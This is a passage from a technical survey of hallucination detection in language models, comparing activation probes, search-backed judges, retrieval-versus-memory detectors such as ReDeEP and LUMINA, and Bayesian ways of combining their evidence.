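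These averages include PopQA, the only one of the datasets that INTRA was trained on. On the other eight, INTRA averages 0.717 over the three models, the judge without search 0.726 and the judge with search 0.777. So on unfamiliar kinds of claim, the probe did slightly worse than asking the model, though it was faster, and the judge with search did clearly better than both.

The results for Llama show where search helped. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, also judged the claims without search.

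| Claims | INTRA | Judge without search | Judge with search | GPT-4.1 without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (similar to INTRA's training data) | 0.893 | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.847 |
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 0.667 | 0.629 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| X-Fact (real-world claims, 25 languages) | 0.571 | 0.519 | 0.733 | 0.628 |
| UHead (long answers by Mistral) | 0.664 | 0.728 | 0.727 | 0.870 |
| WildHallucinations (rare topics) | 0.735 | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.818 |
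| Common Claims | 0.750 | 0.743 | 0.733 | 0.803 |
| CounterFact | 0.791 | 0.754 | 0.743 | 0.908 |
| Companies | 0.930 | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.923 |
| Cities | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.984 | 0.995 |

Search improved Llama's verdicts only on AVeriTeC and X-Fact. On the other datasets, the snippets made little difference or made its verdicts slightly worse. For the two other models, search also helped on PopQA and UHead. AVeriTeC and X-Fact contain claims that fact-checkers had already investigated, so Google may have returned their published verdicts, which wouldn't exist for a new claim.

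GPT-4.1 without search averaged 0.840, ahead of both INTRA and the smaller judges with search. A checking model's own knowledge can therefore matter more than access to five search snippets. But on X-Fact, the small judge with search beat GPT-4.1 by a wide margin. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1 with search, which would be the strongest rival to a probe.

The judge's scores may also understate its ability. Its prompt asks for "TRUE" or "FALSE", and if it outputs nothing else, it can't rank claims that get the same answer. Its AUROC then equals its balanced accuracy, while INTRA's AUROC also reflects small differences between the scores it gives to claims.

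#### Why the comparison doesn't test a combination

Vazhentsev and colleagues suggest that their approach can complement search, but they report no score that uses both. The tie on Llama doesn't show whether combining them would help. Each method there ranks about 22% of pairs of true and false claims in the wrong order, and averaging their scores can help only if the methods get different pairs wrong.

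The two methods may fail on different claims, since their results differ widely on PopQA and X-Fact. But part of the PopQA difference comes from INTRA's training, and a better result on a whole dataset doesn't show that one method corrects the other's mistakes within it. To find out, researchers would need to compare the two methods' scores claim by claim and test a combined score on new data.

### Knowledge that the answers don't show

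If asking a model works about as well as INTRA on unfamiliar claims, a probe needs some other advantage besides speed. One possibility is that activations contain facts that the model fails to express. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge and measure it by how well different scores rank possible answers to the same question:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer).

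They say a model has hidden knowledge when a score from its activations gives a higher K than any score from its output probabilities. The table shows an example for Gemma-2-9B and the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. P(True) is again the model's estimate of the probability that an answer is right.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
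|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma would usually write "BMW" and tends to label it correct when asked. Only the probe ranks both correct answers first. "BMW" resembles the errors that look like correct recall, but here the activations distinguish it from the correct answers. This task is easier than the one Cheang and colleagues tested their probes on, because ranking compares several answers to one question, while a detector usually scores a single claim. With a threshold of 0.5, this probe would reject all six answers, including the correct ones.

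Gekhman and colleagues repeated this for about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe had the highest K for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K averaged 40% higher than that of the best output score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

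This knowledge was hard to use. Choosing the candidate answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the correct answer to the candidates wherever it was missing, accuracy reached 32.0%. Outside evidence could supply these missing answers. For example, a search might find "Volvo Buses", which the probe could then score higher than "BMW".

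The size of the gap depends partly on what the probe is compared with. The probe learned from labelled examples and the output scores had no training, so a model trained to judge answers might do as well as the probe. Obeso and colleagues tested this on long texts by asking Llama models whether their own sentences contained a hallucination. The models reached AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68, and fine-tuning them on the question barely helped. The researchers found this surprising because the training data was similar to the probe's, and they note that a different training setup might do better.

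Newer models may need a different explanation. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but when asked in other ways, they failed to recall 25% to 33% without thinking first. When models thought before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

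Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right prompt may get a model to state knowledge that seems visible only in its activations. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tests for such knowledge by giving a model only the first token of the correct answer. A probe on a model that can reason at length should therefore have to outperform both the model's first answer and its verdict after thinking.

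## Documents against memory in retrieval-augmented answers

Many chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds documents and the model answers with those documents in its prompt. The answer can come from the documents, from what the model learned in training (its memory), or from both.

Suppose a document gives a shop's closing time as 9 p.m. and the model writes 10 p.m. Several detectors try to catch such mismatches by using the model's internal states to estimate how much each word depends on the documents and how much on the model's memory. Research on retrieval-augmented answers usually counts a statement as a hallucination if the documents contradict it or don't support it, even if it is true.

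### ReDeEP's two scores

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) bases its detector on a common account of how language models work. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those in the documents. A feed-forward network then adds information that depends largely on what the model learned in training. Both add their output to a running set of activations, which the model uses after the last layer to predict the next token.

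The external context score measures the use of the documents. For each attention head, the method takes the 10% of document tokens that receive the most attention, averages their final-layer activations into one vector e, and compares it with the activations x of the token the model is writing:

E = (e · x) / (‖e‖ ‖x‖).

This is the cosine similarity of e and x. It is high if the new token is close in meaning to the passage the head attended to.

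The parametric knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward network changes the prediction. The method converts the running activations into next-token probabilities just before and just after the network, then takes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, the same measure that Cheang and colleagues used to sort errors:

P = JSD(before, after).

A regression combines the scores. If F is a set of feed-forward networks and A a set of attention heads, the hallucination score of token t is

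H(t) = Σ α P(t), summed over F, − Σ β E(t), summed over A,

where α and β are positive weights. The score of an answer is the average over its tokens.

This invented example uses one network, one head, α = 1 and β = 0.5. The word "closes" has P = 0.1 and E = 0.8, so its score is 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3. The wrong "10" has P = 0.5 and E = 0.2, so its score is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, which correctly marks it as suspicious. But averaging over a long answer can hide a single false detail. An answer with nine tokens like "closes" and one wrong number averages −0.23, close to the −0.3 of a fully faithful answer.

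The researchers chose the heads and networks by studying Llama-2-7B on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers, summaries and descriptions in which people had marked the hallucinations. Of the model's 1,024 heads, 1,006 had a higher average external score on faithful texts than on hallucinated ones. Feed-forward networks in the later layers had higher parametric scores on hallucinated texts. The link between these parts and hallucination is more than a correlation, because disturbing the selected heads or amplifying the selected networks changed the probability of faithful texts much more than doing the same to other parts of the model.

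ReDeEP has two versions, one that compares single tokens and one that compares whole chunks of text. On RAGTruth, the better version reached AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.82 for three Llama models, 0.02 to 0.04 above the best competing method. On a second dataset with accurate documents, its lead was 0.03 to 0.12.

### How LUMINA measures the same quantities

ReDeEP depends on a choice of heads and layers that may not suit another model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives another reason for caution by describing earlier work in which heads that favoured the context and heads that favoured memory switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) avoids choosing heads and layers by using the model's predictions and all of its layers.

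To measure the use of documents, LUMINA swaps them. The model reads the same question and answer twice, once with the retrieved documents and once with random ones, and the method compares the two sets of next-token probabilities. If the documents mattered, the predictions should differ. The measure of difference is the squared maximum mean discrepancy,

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)],

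where E here stands for an average, a and a′ are tokens drawn from the predictions with the retrieved documents, and b and b′ are tokens drawn from the predictions with the random ones. The function k is ½(1 + cosine similarity of the two tokens' embeddings), so it is 1 for identical tokens. If the model is certain of one token in each case, D reduces to 1 minus their cosine similarity. A switch between near-synonyms with a similarity of 0.9 gives 0.1, while a switch between unrelated words with a similarity of 0 gives 1.

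For the use of memory, LUMINA tracks how late in the network the model settles on its next token. Let p be the final probability of the most likely token and pₗ its probability if the model had to predict from layer l. The score is

R = Σ l · (1 − min(pₗ/p, 1)) / Σ (l / Hₗ),

where the sums run over every layer except the last and Hₗ is the entropy of layer l's prediction. If p is 0.8 and layer 20 gives the token only 0.2, that layer adds 20 × 0.75 = 15 to the numerator. If layer 20 already gives it 0.8, the layer adds nothing. A late decision therefore raises the score, on the theory that the later layers are still adding stored knowledge.

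The final hallucination score is λR − (1 − λ)D, averaged over the tokens, with λ fixed at 0.5.

R also rises when the layers' predictions are uncertain, because a high Hₗ makes the denominator smaller. Part of what LUMINA calls internal knowledge may therefore be uncertainty. When Yeh and colleagues tested the two parts of the fraction separately, the entropy part was the better detector for all four models, although the full formula outperformed both.

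They also tested whether the scores change in the ways their names suggest. The document score was higher with retrieved documents than without, and higher for summaries than for question answering. The memory score was higher without documents. But these tests used more than 65,000 tokens, enough to make even a small average difference statistically significant, so they don't establish that either score is accurate for a single answer.

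#### Results

The table gives AUROCs on RAGTruth and on HalluRAG, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. The researchers used only the HalluRAG questions that could be answered from the supplied text.

| Dataset and model | Best other method | ReDeEP | LUMINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-7B | 0.70 (average entropy) | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| RAGTruth, Llama-2-13B | 0.77 (average entropy) | 0.81 | 0.86 |
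| RAGTruth, Llama-3-8B | 0.71 (perplexity) | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral-7B | 0.78 (Focus) | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-7B | 0.91 (average entropy) | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| HalluRAG, Llama-2-13B | 0.79 (EigenScore) | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| HalluRAG, Mistral-7B | 0.92 (average entropy) | 0.79 | 0.99 |

LUMINA's headline gain of up to 13 points on HalluRAG is over EigenScore, a method that compares sampled answers, on Llama-2-13B. It beats ReDeEP on that dataset by 15 to 24 points. But the paper's precision and recall figures imply that each HalluRAG test had only 79 answers, of which 10 to 20 were hallucinated. With 12 hallucinated answers, as for Llama-2-13B, an AUROC near 0.79 has a standard error of about 0.08. For Llama-2-7B, a plain average of the entropy did almost as well as LUMINA. The RAGTruth results are based on far more answers, and there the gains over ReDeEP range from slightly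 negative to 5 points.

LUMINA had a higher AUROC than SAPLMA, a trained classifier, in five of six tests. This is more impressive because LUMINA needs no labelled training data.

To test imperfect retrieval, the researchers deleted up to 30% of the sentences from the retrieved documents and added sentences from the retrieved documents to the random documents. On a measure that focuses on how many flagged answers are hallucinated, performance was stable for three models and fell by more than 0.1 for Llama-2-13B. The test provides evidence about incomplete documents but not false ones, because deleting a sentence doesn't make the rest untrue.

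GPT-5 sorted 100 of LUMINA's mistakes on RAGTruth by cause. Of the 50 missed hallucinations, 64% were in summaries whose other sentences followed the documents, the same dilution as in the shop example. Of the 50 false alarms, 24% occurred when the documents were vague or irrelevant and the model sensibly declined to answer or used its own knowledge.

#### Scores from a different model

LUMINA also works when the model that processes the answer is not the one that wrote it. Using Llama-2-7B, it detected hallucinations in Llama-3-8B's answers about as well as it did using Llama-3-8B itself, or better. *InterpDetect* (Tan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to Qwen3-0.6b, a small model that needs very little compute. It computed ReDeEP's two scores for every layer and head, 476 numbers in all, and trained a classifier on them using questions about companies' financial reports.

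On answers by the larger GPT-4.1 mini, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.75, compared with 0.77 for GPT-5 as a judge. It caught 94% of the hallucinated answers, but 37% of its warnings were wrong. On Qwen's own answers, GPT-5 scored 0.84 and the classifier 0.75. The labels came from other automatic detectors and judges, so the scores partly measure agreement with those tools.

The scores can show how well GPT-4.1 mini's finished answer fits the documents but not how the model chose its words, a limit they share with probes that read another model's text. ReDeEP reported a link between external context scores and copying heads in Llama, but Tan and colleagues also did not find that link in Qwen. The scores may therefore be good at detecting when a model departed from its documents without accurately explaining why.

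### A departure from the documents can be correct

ReDeEP and LUMINA both assume that the retrieved documents are accurate and relevant, in which case an answer that departs from them is probably wrong. If a document may be wrong, there are more cases to consider.

| | The answer follows the document | The answer follows memory |
|---|---|---|
| **Document right, memory wrong** | True, and the detector passes it | False, and the detector flags it |
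| **Document wrong, memory right** | False, and the detector passes it | True, and the detector flags it |

Suppose a retrieved page wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia and the model answers "Canberra". A detector that works as intended will flag this answer because it comes from the model's memory rather than the page, but will pass "Sydney" if the model copies it. The detector's results in the bottom row are therefore the opposite of what a fact-checker wants, whether the page is outdated, planted or mistaken.

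Better measurement doesn't remove this problem. *CORTEX* (Furumai, Haruta and colleagues, 2026) has a model read each answer with and without the documents and trains a classifier on the change in the model's activations. On RAGTruth questions, the classifier reached token-level AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.94, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 for SAPLMA. The researchers warn that the classifier may treat useful information as groundless if the documents don't contain it, and that it doesn't guarantee factual correctness.

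A detector's performance also depends on what it learned in training. Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, trained a model and a detector together on answers about events too recent for the model to know, so that only the supplied text could support an answer. They tested the detector on questions about popular subjects and compared it with the LoRA probe of Obeso and colleagues, whose labels came from web search.

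| Detector | Text contradicts memory | Text agrees with memory | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGognizer | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| LoRA probe | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| MiniCheck-7B, which compares the answer with the text | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

MiniCheck's high score suggests that the labels in the first column follow the supplied text. Measured against those labels, the score of the probe trained on real-world correctness falls by 0.12 when the text and the model's memory disagree. If the labels had followed the truth and the text had been false, the ranking might well have been different. Neither detector provides a single "hallucination" signal that suits both checking agreement with the text and checking truth.

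### Which source a model follows

How often the bottom row of the first table matters depends on how models respond to false documents. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) tested this in *ClashEval* with 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, years, names and places. They changed the answer in each supporting document by varying amounts, for example multiplying a dose by 0.1 to 10, and compared six models' answers with and without the document. The table shows GPT-4o's choices when only the document or only the model's memory was right.

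| GPT-4o's answer | Document wrong, memory right | Document right, memory wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the document | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| From memory | 32.7% | 4.1% |
| Neither | 6.5% | 5.6% |

Claude Opus followed the wrong documents about half as often (31%) and the right ones equally often (90%), so a model can resist wrong documents better without using right ones less. All six models were less likely to accept an altered value the further it was from their own answer. The models whose token probabilities were available were also less likely to switch when their answer from memory was more probable.

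Wu and colleagues used these probabilities to correct the models. They compared the probability of the answer given from memory with that of the answer given from the document, ranked each among other probabilities of the same type, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 62% to 75%. When the document was wrong, the model accepted it in about 21% of conflicts, down from 61%, but when the document was right, the model rejected it in 17%, up from 4%. The accuracy figure weights both kinds of conflict equally. At those error rates, the correction would cause more errors than it prevented if the document were wrong in fewer than about a quarter of conflicts.

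#### Why earlier studies disagreed

Before ClashEval, studies had reached conflicting results. Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that models followed text contradicting that answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the gap to the quality of the text. The 2021 study replaced a name in an existing passage, so the other details still fit the original answer. The later study used fluent passages written to support a false answer. This is plausible, but the paper's experiments don't vary the quality of the text.

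Jeripity Venkata gave five models a one-sentence false document about each of 450 facts, such as who directed a film. In one condition, the model saw only the document and the question. In another, it had already given its own answer in the conversation. A further test with 100 facts changed the instruction. The table shows how often each model gave the document's answer.

| Model | Document and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
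|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The instruction had by far the largest effect for most models. Once a model had committed to an answer, the subject's fame also mattered. GPT-5.5 then abandoned its answer for 95% of the most obscure subjects, compared with 71% of the best known. Some of this deference was harmless, because the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document.

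Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found in *Task Matters* that how much a conflict between a passage and a model's memory matters depends on the task. They identified questions on which a model consistently gave the same answer, then supplied a passage that agreed with that answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. Conflict had little effect when the model only had to copy a sentence. When GPT-5.2 had to answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage, its accuracy was 89% with an agreeing passage, 34% with a plausible contradiction and 72% with an absurd one.

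GPT-5.2 was thus far worse at ignoring a passage than GPT-5.5 was in the other study. The newer model may be better at this, but the tests also differ. Jeripity Venkata used one-sentence documents and warned the models that the documents might contain errors. The plausible passages in *Task Matters* were real texts supporting an answer that the original dataset also accepted, so an accuracy of 34% doesn't mean that the other 66% of GPT-5.2's answers were false.

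Adding text can make a model more or less likely to follow a passage that contradicts its memory. When Sun, Bai and Dredze repeated a contradicting passage several times, models relied on it more, often as much as when the passage came with an explanation of the conflict. In ClashEval, adding four related documents to the altered one cut the share of cases in which GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer from 58% to 38%. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) reports that a model's choice also changes with the apparent authority of the source, even when the content stays the same.

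### What a conflict tells an outside checker

If a document and a model's memory give incompatible answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. A developer can find such conflicts by asking the model the question with and without the documents, and the checker can then examine the document more closely. Agreement between the document and the model's memory is less informative than it seems, because the model may have learned the fact from the same page that the search returned.

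The model's final answer is separate evidence about whether the document is right, and it is stronger evidence when the model keeps its own answer than when it adopts the document's. GPT-4o's choices in ClashEval illustrate this, assuming that the document and memory were equally likely to be right beforehand. If GPT-4o adopts the document's answer, the chance that the document is right rises only from 50% to 60%, because the model often adopts wrong answers too. If it keeps its own answer, the chance that the document is wrong rises from 50% to 89%.

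Resistance is therefore a useful reason to examine a document, but not enough to reject it. ReDeEP and LUMINA would instead treat it as a reason to suspect the answer. If only one conflict in ten involved a wrong document, the same resistance would raise the chance that the document was wrong from 10% to 47%. The figures also come from a test in which some alterations were absurd and exactly one source was right. Real errors may be subtler, and a model with a strong false association could resist a correct document for the same reason it resists a wrong one.

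The model's choice is also not independent evidence about the claim, because the model has already read the document that the checker will use. A checker that counts both the document and the model's agreement as support may count the same evidence twice. GPT-5.5 repeated 98% of the false one-sentence documents, so its agreement adds almost no evidence. The choice also changes with the instruction, which has no bearing on whether the claim is true. GPT-5.5's agreement with the document was 100% when told to use only the document and 6% when told to use only its own knowledge.

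An answer or probe score obtained before the model sees any documents avoids this double counting, but it can still be wrong and may draw on the same sources as the documents. A system can also keep both the answer from memory and the answer from the documents instead of choosing one. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) criticises earlier methods because they decide in advance which source wins, or how to select the winner, and then return a single answer.

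A separate judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because it has its own memory. In one case from *Task Matters*, a passage claimed that people can treat toothache at home and recommended motor oil. GPT-4o had to decide whether a model's answer matched the reference answer, "Yes". The answer did match, but GPT-4o marked it incorrect because the advice was dangerous. On 50 such judgements, it agreed with people less often than they agreed with each other. Its objection would have been useful for checking whether the advice was true, but the task was to compare two answers. A checker can assess separately whether a document supports a claim and whether the claim is true, and record both results so that neither distorts the other.

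## How much weight each source should get

A checker that has recorded a document verdict and an internal score for a claim still has to decide how likely the claim is to be false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer if the checker knows how often each source produces each result for true and for false claims. In odds form, it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × L(probe) × L(search).

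The odds that a claim is false are the probability that it is false divided by the probability that it is true, so a 10% probability that it is false corresponds to odds of 1/9. Each L is a likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a result occurs for false claims as for true ones.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of all claims are false, and a probe flags 70% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 70/10 = 7, and the absence of a flag has a ratio of 30/90 = 1/3. A search gives one of three results.

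| Search result | Share of false claims | Share of true claims | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 15% | 80% | 0.19 |
| Silent | 35% | 15% | 2.3 |
| Refuted | 50% | 5% | 10 |

If the probe flags a claim and the search refutes it, the odds that the claim is false are 1/9 × 7 × 10 = 7.8, a probability of 88.6%. The next table gives this probability for every combination of probe and search results.

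| | Supported | Silent | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe flags the claim | 12.7% | 64.5% | 88.6% |
| Probe doesn't flag it | 0.7% | 8.0% | 27.0% |

Among 10,000 claims, 405 true ones and 150 false ones would be refuted by the documents but not flagged, so a claim with this result has a 27.0% chance of being false.

Under Bayes' rule, a source's weight depends on the result it gives. Each result adds its own amount to the log odds that the claim is false: 2.3 for a refutation, 1.9 for a flag, 0.8 for a silent search, −1.1 for no flag and −1.7 for a supporting document. A refutation therefore moves the odds more than a flag does, a supporting document slightly less, and a silent search much less.

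An equal-weight average, like those in UniFact's hybrids, understates the chance of falsehood when the probe flags a claim and the outside evidence refutes it. The flag alone would put that chance at 43.8% and the refutation alone at 52.6%, so their average is 48.2%. Bayes' rule gives 88.6% if the two warnings are independent. The averages still put the six combinations of results in exactly the same order as Bayes' rule, so both methods would have the same AUROC even though averaging gives worse probabilities.

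The probabilities also depend on how common false claims are. If half of all claims were false, a claim that the probe didn't flag but outside evidence refuted would have a 77% chance of being false. If one in a hundred were false, the chance would be 3%.

All these ratios concern whether a claim is false. To estimate whether the model is lying, a checker would need to know how often the probe flags lies and how often it flags honest statements, including mistaken ones. A refutation is weaker evidence of lying than of falsehood, because documents refute honest errors as well as lies.

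### Different weights for different kinds of claim

The 27.0% figure depends on the probe catching 70% of false claims of the kind in question. It doesn't hold for associated hallucinations, which look like correct recall inside the model. Suppose that for claims about well-known people, the probe flags false claims no more often than true ones. The absence of a flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a refuted claim that isn't flagged has a 52.6% probability of being false, not 27.0%. A checker that used the average ratio would wrongly divide the odds that the claim is false by three.

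Cheang and colleagues' detection rates for LLaMA suggest that the absence of a flag should lower the odds that a claim is a guess by a factor of about seven, but lower the odds that it is an associated error by a factor of less than two.

A checker can tell in advance what type of question the model was asked, but not what kind of error it may have made. Tong and colleagues sorted errors by cause afterward, using extra tests of the model's knowledge, and they don't intend the categories for choosing a detector. The table shows their AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on four types of question.

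| Questions | Best probe | Best uncertainty method | Best evidence checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists, with full profiles as evidence | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Weights that suited the scientist questions would do badly on the maths problems, where wrong answers usually come from faulty working rather than a false fact that a document could correct. Choosing the best method in each column inflates the results for all three types, but not by enough to explain the reversals.

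The right weights can also change with the task when the documents and the question are both available. A fusion method described below scored 0.07 to 0.10 AUROC higher than a document checker on texts written from database records, but 0.02 to 0.03 lower on answers to questions. Similarly, *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that no judge did best on every type of hallucination, and that judges with similar accuracy could make opposite kinds of mistake.

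The weights can also vary with each query. In *RAL2M* (2026), a study of judges for an automated service system, weights that adapted to the query beat simple voting. At least one judge was right in 98.5% of cases, but a system that relies on the judges could reach that accuracy only by picking a correct judge every time, without being told which judges are correct.

### Sources that share their errors

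Multiplying the ratios assumes that the sources are independent given whether the claim is true. Among false claims, for instance, the probe must be as likely to flag those that the search misses as those that it refutes. A probe trained on search verdicts may violate this assumption. In the extreme case, it flags exactly the claims that the search refutes, so a flag adds no information and the probability that a refuted claim is false should stay at 52.6%. Multiplying the ratios would count the ratio of 10 twice and give 91.7%.

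Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for less extreme cases. If two sources accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the invented example, the probe fails to flag 30% of false claims, and the search finds support for 15% of them. If these errors are independent, 4.5% of false claims pass both checks, but a correlation of 0.28 raises that to 9.1%. The chance that a claim passing both checks is false then doubles from 0.7% to 1.4%, assuming the two sources are still independent on true claims.

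The 0.28 is the average correlation that Gorbett and colleagues measured between probes on two different models, using 15 open models and five datasets. For the models' written verdicts, it was 0.25. Both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of false claims, while both written verdicts in a pair accepted 13.3%. The probes' rate was lower only because they were more accurate. A probe and a document search may share fewer errors than two probes do, though the study didn't test such pairs.

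Choosing sources that differ helps less if the new source is also less accurate. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly.

The problem grows with the number of sources. Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, combine signals from many steps to estimate whether an AI agent completed its task. They show that if K signals have bell-shaped distributions and the same correlation ρ with one another, adding up their logarithms overstates the evidence by a factor of

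1 + (K − 1)ρ.

Suppose a checker samples ten answers from one model, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and the correlation between answers is 0.5. Multiplying the ratios gives 1,024, which looks like overwhelming evidence but treats the answers as independent. To correct for the correlation, the checker divides the number of answers by 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The ten answers then count as about 1.8 independent ones, and the combined ratio is 2^(10/5.5), or about 3.5.

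Judges overlap in the same way. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that a panel of nine leading models provides only about as much information as two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 in the formula above.

### Weighting sources by their amount of evidence

Fixed weights also give a source the same influence whether or not it returned any evidence. If a search returns no relevant passage and the system scores this as 0.5, averaging moves the result towards 0.5 even though the search provided no evidence. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (Kaman, 2026) avoids this with a method called Z-FMN, which weights each source in proportion to the evidence it has.

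Z-FMN checks whether the supplied documents support an answer. It treats the answer's content words as concepts in a network and links words that are close in a sentence's grammar, such as "fire" and "extinguish". The links are worth checking because an answer can attach the wrong person to a real event even when each word is right on its own.

For each link, the method collects r units of evidence that it is supported and s units that it isn't, then forms an "opinion" made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u:

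b = r / (r + s + 2), d = s / (r + s + 2), u = 2 / (r + s + 2).

The three add up to 1, and the probability that the link is supported is b + u/2. With no evidence, u is 1 and the probability is one half.

The evidence comes from three sources. The first is the target model's word probabilities in the answer and in ten more sampled answers. The second is an entailment model, which estimates whether the documents support or contradict the sentence. Its probabilities of support, e, and contradiction, c, count as 10e and 10c units of evidence, and a neutral result adds nothing. The third is a version of SelfCheckGPT, which measures how far the sampled answers contradict the sentence.

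To combine two opinions, Z-FMN computes

b = (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / κ, u = u₁u₂ / κ, where κ = u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂.

The formula multiplies each source's belief by the other source's uncertainty, so the more certain source has more influence. Suppose the first source has belief 0.6 and uncertainty 0.2, and a nearly neutral source has belief 0.05 and uncertainty 0.9. Then κ is 0.92, the combined belief is (0.54 + 0.01)/0.92 = 0.60, and the combined uncertainty is 0.18/0.92 = 0.20. The nearly neutral source barely changes the result, whereas a plain average of the two probabilities would have cut the chance that the link is supported from 0.70 to 0.60.

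The formula is equivalent to adding up the evidence for and against the claim. The first opinion corresponds to 6 units for and 2 against, and the neutral opinion adds about 0.1 to each side. If the entailment model were instead 90% sure of a contradiction, it would add 9 units against, and the probability that the claim is true would fall from 0.70 to 0.37.

#### What the method gained

Kaman tested Z-FMN on 1,350 RAGTruth answers from three models. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the models and tasks.

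| Method | Links | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Word probability alone | 0.610 | 0.600 |
| SelfCheckGPT alone | 0.725 | 0.729 |
| Source entailment alone | 0.767 | 0.753 |
| Plain mean of the three sources | 0.787 | 0.772 |
| Z-FMN | 0.793 | 0.762 |
| Classifier trained on the same evidence | 0.802 | 0.786 |

Z-FMN beats the plain mean on links by only about 0.005 AUROC, and the plain mean scores higher on concepts. The amount of evidence does matter within Z-FMN. When Kaman kept each source's probability but gave every opinion the same uncertainty, AUROC on links fell to 0.778, below the plain mean. But most of the benefit of fusion came from having several sources rather than from how they were weighted.

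This study uses word probability as its internal signal, not a probe on activations. Without the consistency score, adding word probabilities to source entailment raised the result on links by only about 0.01, to about 0.776.

The method also assumes that its sources are independent, but the word-probability and consistency scores use the same ten sampled answers, as Kaman acknowledges. Suppose the model invents a detail, writes it with a probability of 0.9, and repeats it in every answer. The word-probability score adds 9.9 units for the detail and 1.1 against, and the consistency score adds 10 units for it. If the entailment model is 90% sure that the documents contradict the detail, it adds 9 units against. The method then gives the detail a 65% chance of being supported, compared with 50% if the sampled answers counted only once.

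Z-FMN's probabilities are also poorly calibrated. They differed from the observed frequencies by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.01 for the trained classifier. The main reason is that Z-FMN starts every link at a probability of one half, although only 7.4% of the links in the test were hallucinated. Kaman suggests correcting the probabilities with a small labelled sample, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

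The uncertainty also helps distinguish hallucinated links that the documents contradict from those that they never mention. It did so with an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.60 for the final probability. A reviewer can use it to decide whether to reread the passage or look for evidence elsewhere.

### A probe combined with a text-based detector

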